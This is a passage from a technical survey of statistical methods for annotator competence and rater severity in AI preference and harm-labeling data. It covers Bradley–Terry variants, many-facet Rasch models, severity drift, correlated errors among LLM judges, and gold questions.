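β_k = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

The sums cover annotator k's comparisons. A choice that contradicts the current scores has a negative d_i, so it lowers β, and a wider gap between the scores lowers it more.

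A prior also pulls each competence toward zero, which matters most for annotators with few comparisons. Suppose all the gaps are 1 and an annotator agrees with the scores 80% of the time. The estimate of β is 1.39 without the prior. With the prior, it is 0.90 after 10 comparisons and 1.26 after 60.

Shejole and colleagues prove that, under restrictive conditions, any local optimum in an M-step is close to the best one. The proof assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect annotator would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. It also requires the number of comparisons to exceed a multiple of the number of annotators times the number of items. That product is 37 million for the face-age data, which has only 250,249 comparisons. The evidence for BoRaEM on real data therefore comes from experiments.

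### Simulated annotators and planted spammers

In the first set of simulations, 500 annotators with competences spread evenly from −1 to 1 made between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons of 100 items. BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and HBTL, which is Jin and colleagues' version of the scaled form, ranked the items well, while methods that ignore competence did poorly regardless of the number of comparisons. BoRaEM was steadier than Crowd-BT below 4,000 comparisons. When Shejole and colleagues divided 25,000 comparisons among more and more annotators, every method's accuracy fell, but Crowd-BT's fell much faster than BoRaEM's.

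The successes in this setting are hard to interpret because about half of the simulated annotators invert, so the labels don't show which direction is right. Shejole and colleagues describe a rule for fixing the scale but none for fixing the sign. They also report the same accuracy on the face-age data whether all competences started at a negative value or at the matching positive value. Under the formula alone, those two starts would produce opposite rankings, so some additional step apparently set the direction.

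In a second set of simulations, no annotator had a negative competence. With few comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry now did better than the models that estimate competence. At 2,000 comparisons, each annotator had made only four on average, too few to tell which annotators were competent.

Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the face-age data, in numbers equal to 10% to 80% of the original annotator count. At the highest level, spammers made up 44.4% of all annotators. Each spammer made about as many comparisons as a real annotator. In separate tests, the spammers chose at random, always favored one side of the screen, or deliberately inverted the answer. A final test mixed the three types equally.

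BoRaEM and the two models by Jin and colleagues were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Plain Bradley–Terry and BARP lost much of their accuracy. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT inconsistently, listing it among the robust methods in one place and among those that degrade in another.

### Results on real comparisons

On the original data, without planted spammers, the differences were much smaller. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the correct order.

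| Method | Face age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| BARP | 79.08 | 68.19 |
| FactorBT | 79.16 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| HBTL | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 |

BoRaEM beat plain Bradley–Terry by 0.20 points on face age and 1.55 points on reading difficulty, where Crowd-BT did best. BoRaEM and HBTL use the same formula for an annotator's choices, so their nearly matching results are unsurprising. BoRaEM beats HBTL more clearly on speed, taking about 7 seconds on the face-age data compared with HBTL's 83.

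These percentages include pairs that nobody compared, and they do not count outvoted correct labels. In the face-age data nobody could be outvoted, because each pair had only one annotator.

Chen and colleagues tested consensus filtering directly on the reading data, which had several annotators per pair. They took a majority vote on each pair and fitted Bradley–Terry to the winners. With the best setting for each method, this ordered 67.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry on all the labels and 69.8% for Crowd-BT. Keeping every label worked better than voting first, even without a model of the annotators, probably because voting discards the size of each majority.

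### Why planted adversaries make such a difference

A simple calculation explains why modeling competence helps so much more in some datasets than in others. Suppose the gaps are small and the developer knows every β. The best weight for each vote is then proportional to β. Plain Bradley–Terry weights all votes equally, which makes it about as precise as the ideal weighting would be with only this share of the labels:

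(average of β)² / (average of β²)

| Annotators | Share of labels |
|---|---:|
| Half with β = 1, half with β = 0.6 | 94% |
| 55.6% with β = 1, 44.4% with β = 0 | 56% |
| 55.6% with β = 1, 44.4% with β = −1 | 1.2% |

When annotators differ only moderately, equal weighting wastes 6% of the labels, and errors in estimating competence can erase much of the gain from weighting by it. Random annotators dilute the signal, but inverting annotators do far more harm because each one cancels a good annotator's vote. A model that identifies inverting annotators can reverse their choices and use nearly all the data. Chen and colleagues expect that bad annotators will rarely outnumber good ones in practice, so tests with many planted adversaries mainly show how well a method withstands an attack.

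The face-age data also had few careless answers left to correct. Pavlichenko and Ustalov admitted only the top half of the platform's workers and required at least four seconds per task. They mixed in gold questions about people more than 20 years apart in age and blocked workers who answered them wrongly. Each page had one gold question, and the average worker completed about 20 pages. Someone clicking at random would answer all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts. Most annotators who remained could therefore recognize large age differences, although the gold questions did not test their judgment of small ones.

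Errors in the recorded ages may hide some of the remaining differences between methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that many of the dataset's age and gender labels are wrong, and reconstructs the ages from the actors' dates of birth. When a recorded age is wrong, a method can lose accuracy for ordering two people correctly.

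## Estimating severity and use of the rating scale

An annotator's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, but it can change the result when they score answers one at a time or decide whether a single answer is harmful. Exam boards face the same problem with strict and lenient examiners, and a standard tool for it is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989.

### The many-facet Rasch model

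The many-facet version of the Rasch model has a separate term for each thing that can move a rating up or down. On a scale of ordered categories, such as scores from 1 to 5, it sets

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k. The left side is the log odds of giving score k instead of the score just below it. The right side has four terms:

- θ is the quality of the answer.
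- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Raters may give high scores for fluency more freely than for factual accuracy.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τ_k is the threshold for score k, which shows how hard that step is compared with the other steps on the scale.

All four terms are measured in logits, where one logit is a difference of 1 in log odds. Suppose an answer has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the thresholds for scores 2 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows how often two raters would give each score.

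| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severity 0 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.9 |
| Severity 1 | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.0 |

The extra logit of severity lowers this answer's score by 0.9 points. An answer of quality 3 would lose only 0.3 points, from 4.8 to 4.5, because it is near the top of the scale. Adding a fixed number of points to every score from a strict rater would therefore correct some scores too much and others too little. After the developer fits the model to the ratings, the estimated θ is the answer's score adjusted for who rated it.

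The word "severe" can mislead on a harm scale. In the formula, a severe rater is less likely to choose the higher category. This rater is a harsh critic when higher categories mean better answers, but when they mean more harm, the rater applies the harm label less readily and most people would call them lenient.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Some stay near the middle, a habit called centrality, which the model can represent by giving each rater their own thresholds. If a rater's thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, twice as far apart as before, answers of quality −1 and 1 get average scores of 2.5 and 3.5, compared with 2.1 and 3.9 from a rater with the original thresholds. The better answer still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 1.7 points to 1.

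### How severity changes a vote

A yes-or-no harm label has only one step. If the item's position on the scale already includes the criterion and the threshold, the model becomes

P(rater says "harmful") = σ(item − severity)

Three raters with severities of −1, 1 and 1.5 would call an item at 0.5 harmful with probabilities of 82%, 38% and 27%. If raters judge independently, the probability that a majority of these three calls the item harmful is 46%. For three raters of average severity, who would each call it harmful with a probability of 62%, it is 68%. The more likely label changes from "harmful" to "safe" only because of who is on the panel.

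The model can correct for this once it has estimated the raters' severities from other items. Suppose three raters with severities of 1, 1 and 1.5 judge an item, and only one of them calls it harmful. This result is most probable if the item's position is 0.46, where a rater of average severity would call it harmful 61% of the time. If the developer's rule is to label an item harmful when an average rater probably would, the developer should therefore overrule the 2–1 majority. If all three raters had average severity, the same vote would put the item at −0.69, and the majority label would stand.

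For a given panel, the estimate of the item's position depends only on how many of the three raters said "harmful", not on which ones did. The model restores this outvoted label because the panel as a whole was reluctant to apply it, whereas a competence model would restore it because the dissenter had a good record. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.2 logits, so three votes are weak grounds for changing a label.

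Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent, which explains this behavior. Generalized versions give each rater a slope that multiplies the right side of the formula, much as β multiplies the score gap in the scaled form of Bradley–Terry. A consistent rater's vote then counts for more, so the result depends on which raters dissented.

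Neither version can remove a severity that all the raters share. Adding the same amount to every severity and every item position leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers usually set the average severity to zero. If the raters at −1, 1 and 1.5 were the whole pool, their average of 0.5 would become the new zero, and the item at 0.5 would move to 0. The estimates would imply that an average rater is undecided about the item. The developer needs items with known answers, or ratings from a trusted group outside the pool, to find out whether the whole pool is too reluctant.

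### When severity cancels

When one rater judges answers A and B on the same criterion, the difference between the two positions is

(θ_A − δ − ρ) − (θ_B − δ − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

When one rater compares two responses on the same criterion, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty cancel out. Severity still matters for ratings, harm labels, and pairs that a developer builds from different raters' scores.

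Suppose the ibuprofen warning has quality 1 and another answer has quality 0.4. With the original thresholds, two raters would give them these average scores:

| Rater | Warning | Other answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severity 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Severity −0.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Both raters prefer the answer with the warning. But if the strict rater scores only that answer and the lenient rater scores only the other, the averages are 3.0 and 3.8, and the developer records a preference for the worse answer. This happens whenever the difference in severity is larger than the difference in quality, here 1.5 compared with 0.6. A reward model trained on such pairs learns partly from how the developer assigned raters.

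Averaging can also cancel severity, provided that the same raters score every answer. All the averages then move together, so their order is safe.

Other rating habits do not cancel as easily. Centrality shrinks the difference between a rater's two scores, which may make a clear preference look slight. *BA-DPO* (2026) points out that, in the BARP model, a leaning toward one group of answers cancels only if both answers belong to that group.

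*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) corrected for two such habits at once. It collected clinicians' judgments of possible answers to questions about mental health care, then added an offset and a slope for each annotator to a Bradley–Terry model. Limits on both values preserved most of the differences between individual annotators. The answer that the question's creator preferred always ranked in the top three with these terms, but sometimes ranked fifth without them. This comparison uses a standard from outside the vote, which is rare in work on severity, but it depends entirely on the question where the preferred answer ranked lowest under each model.

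### Why raters must share items

Suppose Ana and Ben score one batch of answers and their ratings average 3.9, while Chloe and Dana score a different batch and theirs average 3.0. Either the second batch is worse or Chloe and Dana are stricter. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, because lowering the estimated quality of the whole second batch and the estimated severity of its raters by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. To tell the explanations apart, the developer needs either a link between the two groups or the assumption that the batches are equally good on average, which is reasonable if a large number of answers were assigned at random.

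The model can compare two annotators who share no items, as long as other annotators link them. For example, if Ana and Ben share some items, and Ben and Chloe share others, the model can compare Ana with Chloe.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows how to design such links for a large crowd. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 online workers rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker rated 20 new comments and six from a common reference set, and four workers rated each new comment. Both groups of comments ranged from supportive to extremely hateful, so no worker saw only mild or only extreme examples. The researchers estimated a reliability of 94% for the differences in severity between workers.

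A large dataset can be connected even when parts of it are not. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* fitted the model to 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for doctors and could compare all the examiners. Three sittings of the exam were enough to do this in each of three trials. But when the researchers tried two pairs of sittings, one pair split into 19 groups, and the model could not compare examiners in different groups.

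Consensus filtering can cause a similar loss. If developers discard every item without unanimous labels before estimating severity, the raters who share the remaining items agree on all of them, leaving no evidence that one is stricter than another. Developers therefore need the contested items to estimate severity, even if they later exclude them from training.

There is no reliable figure for how much overlap is enough. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* cites guidance that as little as 7% of the data can provide an adequate link, but describes the evidence as very sparse. In one simulation it reviews, estimates based on three, six or eight shared performances per examiner were almost identical. In another, estimates became steadily less consistent as the number of shared performances fell.

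Even a connected design may contain too few ratings per item, and adjusting for severity removes one source of error but does not make up for the missing ratings. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, simulated exams in which either all the raters or only two or three of them scored each candidate. The typical error in a candidate's estimated ability was 0.32 standard deviations with all five or ten raters, 0.47 with three and 0.55 with two.

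### Severity that changes over time

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole project. Uto cites several studies in which severity changed over hours or days of rating, a pattern called severity drift. Suppose a rater has a severity of 0 on Monday and 1 by Thursday. The chance that the rater labels an item at 0.5 as harmful falls from 62% to 38%. A model with constant severity would estimate this rater's severity at about 0.5, so it would overestimate how harmful Monday's items are and underestimate Thursday's.

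The obvious remedy is to estimate a separate severity for each rater and each day, but this leaves fewer ratings for each estimate. Uto's model assumes instead that today's severity is probably close to yesterday's:

severity on day t = severity on day t − 1 + a random change

The model also estimates how much each rater's severity typically changes from day to day. When there is little data for one day, that day's severity estimate stays close to those for the neighboring days.

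In Uto's simulations with two raters per candidate, linking the days in this way reduced the typical error in severity from 0.40 to 0.28, but the error in the candidates' ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. The main benefit is therefore that a project manager can find out which raters are drifting and when. The simulations gave the model an advantage, because the simulated severities followed the pattern that it assumes.

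Drift that all raters share is harder to detect. If everyone rates the items in the same order and gradually becomes stricter, the later items look worse. In an essay-scoring project, Uto gave each of ten raters the same essays in a different random order, so an essay that one person scored on the first day might be scored by another on the fourth. The model can then separate changes in the raters from differences between the essays.

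Ratings may also depend on what the rater has just read. An average answer can look poor after an excellent one. Mignemi and colleagues add a term for each rater that links the current rating to the quality of the previous item. They also let raters become more or less discriminating over a session through learning or fatigue. These effects can change from one item to the next, so a daily severity estimate would miss them.

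Developers of preference data often lack the records to test for drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably identify annotators, and usually lack information about breaks, workload or what annotators read earlier. Ordinary severity drift would still cancel out in a paired comparison made at one moment, but the distress effect they propose would not, because it would shift the comparison itself.

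### A changed ranking of summarization systems

Severity adjustment can appear to change which AI system is best. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzed 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI project on summarizing news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "systems", two of which were human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article.

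Three raters were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compared the raw averages with a Rasch model that had no rater terms and a many-facet model that had a severity and a set of thresholds for each rater.

| Method | Order of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Raw average | T5, supervised 6.7B, human feedback 6.7B |
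| Rasch model without rater terms | T5, human feedback 6.7B, supervised 6.7B |
| Many-facet Rasch model | The two human-feedback models (6.7B and 1.3B), T5, supervised 6.7B |

T5 and the supervised model learned from example summaries, while the human-feedback models also learned from people's preferences. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. After adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved above the previous leaders and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores were misleading because some systems had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

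The study is presented as a proof of concept, and its data are limited. Many summaries had only one rater, and only 371 had two or more. No outside measure shows which of the three rankings is correct.

The design also makes severity an unlikely explanation for the new order. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. A rater who is equally strict with every system lowers all 19 scores together, so the cancellation result applies. One human-feedback model also moved up a place under the statistical model with no rater terms, which cannot adjust for severity.

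A more likely explanation is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system. They tried a joint model that included the system as a term, but could not estimate it. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point. Suppose systems X and Y both have quality 0.5. Raters with severities of 0, 1 and 2 score X, and raters with severities of 0, −1 and −2 score Y. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, it estimates X's quality at −0.5 and Y's at 1.5, a difference of two logits even though the systems are equally good.

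The developer can correct this if the rater with severity 0, who appears as −1 in the first fit and 1 in the second, is the same person in both. Shifting each scale so that this rater's severity is 0 brings both systems back to 0.5. In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) explains that separately fitted tests need to be linked in this way through shared raters and tasks. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* also requires some overlap, such as common items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could have used their shared raters and criteria as links, but they don't describe doing so.

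If the same raters scored every system and each rater's severity stayed constant, the separate fits would share a zero point. But severity would then have little effect on the systems' ranking. A real reversal in the ranking would require the raters to divide their work unevenly among the systems, which the design mostly prevented.

The separate fits also allow a rater to be estimated as severe with one system and lenient with another. For the leading human-feedback model, the adjustment relied on severe ratings, including those from the rater who kept to the middle. If that rater disliked this system's summaries for good reasons, the adjustment would remove part of a valid judgment as severity. The published ranking therefore shows that the choice of statistical model matters, but it does not establish that the human-feedback systems were better.

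Models fitted separately to two groups of raters can still be compared on how they order the items, because the order does not depend on where either scale has its zero. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet model to human ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 language models. The rank correlation between the two scales was 0.37, and it rose to 0.69 when they used only expert raters and the larger models.

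### Language models on a human hate-speech scale

Researchers can place AI raters on a scale built from the human ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanized a group or called for violence. Kennedy and colleagues used the many-facet model to combine the answers into a single hatefulness score, adjusted for each annotator's severity.

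Kennedy and colleagues wanted each annotator to interpret the questions consistently, but they did not require annotators to agree with one another. Two annotators with severities of −1 and 1.5 would give the same yes-or-no answer about an item at 0.5 only 35% of the time, even if both behaved exactly as the model predicts. They did remove some annotators whose answers fitted the model poorly, but a consistently strict annotator can pass this filter.

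Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer the same ten questions. To place the models on the human scale, they kept the comment scores and question difficulties from the human data and estimated only each model's severity and the thresholds. They used 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations.

All nine models had lower severity than the median human annotator, which on this scale means they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, had −0.76. If a rater with severity 0 would apply a label half the time, GPT-5.4 would apply it 54% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 68%. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher severity, with a correlation of 0.52.

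A single severity estimate for each model was too simple, however. The models applied the general label "hate speech" even more readily than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less ready to label a comment as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide. In one example, 65% of human annotators and 22% of the models rated a comment about an immigrant as dehumanizing. Severity also depended on the target of the comment. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily. Subtracting a single number from a model's ratings would not remove these differences.

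Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree closely on a scale that does not work. On a working scale, each step up should be harder than the one before, so the thresholds should rise. If the threshold between "neither" and "agree" were 1 but the one between "agree" and "strongly agree" were −1, and these were the only three answers, a comment at 0 would get "neither" 42% of the time, "agree" 16% and "strongly agree" 42%. "Agree" would not be the most likely answer for any comment, so the category would not mark a middle level of harm.

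When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the language models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were badly out of order. Yet the models agreed closely on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.697 for people. If all the models jump from one end of the scale to the other at the same comments, they agree and a consensus filter would keep their ratings, even though their middle answers carry little information.

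Sachdeva and Boudol repaired this fault by merging answer categories in the way that had worked for the human data, where the genocide question had also needed repair. The model-based scale then ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

### An audit of severity in AI judges

AI judges can differ in severity much more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models each score the same 977 Portuguese exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they showed almost nothing of this difference in severity. On a set of English essays, each scored by two trained human raters, the two raters differed by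 at most 1% of the scale on average, while the spread among the AI judges was 15% to 33%.

Severity also changed when a provider updated a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a developer built preference pairs from scores by both Sonnet versions, answers scored by the older version would have an average advantage of 133 points. Scoring both answers in each pair with the same version would avoid this.

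Severity did not clearly affect which judge ranked highest. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with human scores, corrected each for severity, and ranked them again on essays not used in the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change was 0.029 on the agreement measure. Sunkavalli therefore found no large effects, but the test could not detect small ones, because random corrections could produce changes of up to about 0.107.

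Correcting for each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about individual essays. The judges were also harsher toward better essays on two of four sets of English essays, and harsher toward weaker ones on another. In either case, a constant correction that is right on average would be wrong at both ends of the scale.

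Human-scored essays were better for detecting change. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have caught four of the five updates Sunkavalli studied, each at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

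## When agreement is a poor guide to competence

When the correct answers are unknown, an annotator model estimates competence largely from agreement between annotators. If several annotators share a mistake, the model can therefore overestimate their competence and underestimate that of the people who disagree with them.

### Five annotators and a shared mistake

Suppose five annotators label 1,000 medical answers, half of them dangerous and half safe. Three of them check drug interactions against the same outdated list, which leads them to label 100 dangerous answers safe and 100 safe answers dangerous. The other two annotators are always right. All five agree on 800 answers and split 3–2 in favor of the wrong label on the other 200.

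A majority vote gets those 200 answers wrong. If the developer starts EM from the majority labels, the first M-step scores the three at 100% and the two at 80%. An accuracy of 100% would give a vote infinite weight, so suppose the developer caps it at 99%. On each contested answer, the odds in favor of the wrong label are 99³ to 4², or about 60,000 to 1. If the model instead gave all five annotators their average score of 92%, it would assign the wrong label a probability of only 92%. Estimating each annotator's competence separately corrects none of the 200 errors and gives the wrong labels far higher odds than a shared score would.

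A unanimity filter would do better in that all 800 labels it kept would be right, but it would discard the 200 contested answers, along with the 400 correct labels that the two careful annotators gave them.

The wrong solution fits the data better than the correct one, so the starting point is not to blame. If the developer started EM from the correct labels, it would stay there, with the three annotators at 80% and the two at 100%. But the model treats errors as independent, and the wrong solution requires only 400 errors (two annotators wrong on 200 answers each), while the correct one requires 600. The observed labels are about 10²¹⁷ times as probable under the wrong solution, and collecting more answers of the same kind widens the gap.

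The developer can at least detect that something is wrong. If the two annotators each erred independently on 20% of the answers, they would both be wrong on about 40, but in the fitted model they are both wrong on 200. The developer could find this mismatch by comparing the model's predictions with the real votes, as Han and colleagues did for the dentists. The comparison would show that the annotators form two camps, but not which camp is right.

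### How often errors are shared

Conditional independence, the assumption that annotators err independently given the true label, fails here. Recent measurements show that AI judges violate it badly.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared the errors of ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by the formula for correlated votes the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On another set of pairs, three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if their errors had been independent.

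More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the excess agreement, but tempting wrong answers also mislead a panel into agreeing on a mistake.

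Switching to another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a different kind of automated judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and shared training, but its data could not separate them.

The pattern in the five-annotator example also occurs in real panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majorities in one dataset and 97 of 523 in another. These counts leave out any correct majorities that the removal would have overturned. A low average correlation does not guarantee a reliable majority. When the researchers altered reference labels so that errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the correlation between votes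 fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority had become less reliable.

For human annotators, the evidence is less direct. The Dawid–Skene model predicted less agreement among the dentists than they showed, as one would expect if some X-rays mislead everyone. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* points to questions where a wrong answer is intuitively appealing, which can mislead a whole crowd of online workers.

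In a more recent example, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for prompts in this dataset that ask for the same thing in different words. Two such prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Their average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the whole pool. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3 even though 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, because those individual differences canceled out. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, so the 15-point gap may partly reflect a real difference in what the two reactor prompts ask for.

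### Solutions that the labels cannot separate

The five-annotator data have two solutions that fit unequally well. Swapping the good and bad annotators in a solution gives a reversed one that fits exactly as well. But the swap also turns a dataset with 2% harmful answers into one with 98%, so a developer who knows that harm is rare can reject the reversed solution. Otherwise the developer can assume, as Han and colleagues do, that no annotator is worse than chance.

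That assumption rules out only the two reversed solutions. Reversing the correct solution puts the three annotators at 20% and the two careful ones at 0%, and reversing the wrong solution puts the three at 0% and the two at 20%. In both remaining solutions everybody scores at least 80%, so the assumption gives no basis for choosing the correct one.

Preference data can hide competence in another way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive chatbot users are when they choose between two answers to their own question. Each user judges different pairs, so there are no overlapping labels. Cai and Li's solution is to draw the two answers from different models, A and B, and count how often each user prefers A:

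P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. Suppose all users pick A 60% of the time. Two explanations fit these choices equally well. The users may be fully attentive and prefer A slightly more often than not (η = 1, μ = 0.6), or they may be clicking mostly at random when they would always prefer A if they paid full attention (η = 0.2, μ = 1).

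Cai and Li suggest settling the matter with prior knowledge, such as a limit of 0.7 on μ, or with a few tens of expert labels. That may be too few labels when the models are close. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.07, so an estimate one standard error too high, 0.67, would make a fully attentive user look only 59% attentive. With a true μ of 0.9, an estimate one standard error too high would make the same user look about 90% attentive.

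The method also depends on a form of agreement. A careful user with unusual needs who prefers the weaker model's answers looks inattentive, because the population prefers the other model.

### Few labels and the pull of a prior

An annotator with only a few labels can look perfect or hopeless by chance. Priors reduce this problem by pulling each estimate toward a typical value, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the prior is equivalent to ten earlier items, eight of them labeled correctly. The table adds each annotator's actual record to this prior, assuming we know which labels are correct, and shows the resulting weight of their vote.

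| Record | Raw accuracy | Accuracy with prior | Vote weight with prior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 3 correct | 100% | 85% | 1.70 |
| 0 of 3 correct | 0% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 95 of 100 correct | 95% | 94% | 2.69 |

The prior keeps the estimate of the first annotator's competence close to average until there is more evidence. Without it, this annotator would outvote any number of colleagues after three labels.

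This caution also delays recognition of real experts. Two annotators with a typical accuracy of 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, and a pharmacist who starts from the same prior needs 25 correct labels in a row to outweigh them. In a project where people label only a dozen items each, one annotator would almost never overrule two. The same caution also prevents many false rescues. Having few labels is one reason Dawid–Skene sometimes did no better than a vote in the benchmarks.

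Priors vary in strength. Han and colleagues center theirs on 73% accuracy for positive items and 88% for negative ones, but these priors are wide. For negative items, anything from 50% to 98% is within one standard deviation, so a few dozen labels can easily outweigh them.

Shrinkage reduces random error but has almost no effect on shared error. After 1,000 items, the prior in the table would lower the three mistaken annotators' scores from 100% to 99.8% and leave the other two at 80%. To learn that the other two are right, the developer needs information from outside the annotators' votes.

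### Gold questions

Gold questions test competence most directly. The developer can mix in questions that resemble the others but have answers a specialist has checked against current evidence. If each has a 20% chance of exposing an annotator who relies on the outdated list, that annotator would pass all of them 11% of the time with ten questions and only 1% of the time with twenty.

How the developer uses the results matters as much as collecting them. The developer can fix the known labels and run EM on all 1,000 answers, or use the same prior as before to estimate accuracy from the gold questions alone. The next table assumes that 20 of the 1,000 answers are gold questions and that the three annotators miss four of them, the expected number.

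| Source of the accuracy estimates | The three | The two | Probability that the two are right on a contested answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All votes, 20 gold labels fixed | 99.6% | 80.4% | about 1 in a million |
| 20 gold questions only | 80% | 93% | 75% |
| 100 gold questions only | 80% | 98% | 98% |

In the first row, four known mistakes have little effect because the three seem to be right on the other 996 answers. The correct solution would not fit better until more than 300 of the 1,000 labels were fixed. A developer who adds a few gold labels to a Dawid–Skene model can therefore get almost the same confident errors as before.

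In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions whose answers are certain and which look like ordinary items. If there are too few, annotators may learn to recognize them. In an experiment with 90 online annotators, Liu and colleagues compared realistic gold questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Performance on the realistic questions better distinguished annotators who were accurate on the other items from those who were not.

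To find suitable questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues choose the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then review them. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. But these pairs are mostly easy, so they reveal carelessness better than ignorance. All five annotators in the example might pass. If the reward model had learned from labels based on the outdated list, the two who were right could even fail. The test needs questions whose answers experts are certain of, including some that ordinary annotators get wrong.

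The extra labeling is affordable. MultiPref annotators gave about 184 labels each on average, so 20 gold questions each would add about 11% to their labeling. The developer pays the experts only once per question.

Bonuses complicate the picture, because people adjust to the test. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on the gold questions. An annotator who is almost certain to pass can save effort by doing slightly worse, so the best strategy moves toward the pass mark as the test becomes more precise. Near the pass mark, luck still decides many results. The variance of the pass-or-fail outcome shrinks only in proportion to

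1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of gold questions. Increasing n from 25 to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4. If annotators did not adjust their effort, it would fall exponentially.

### Expert relabeling and repeated items

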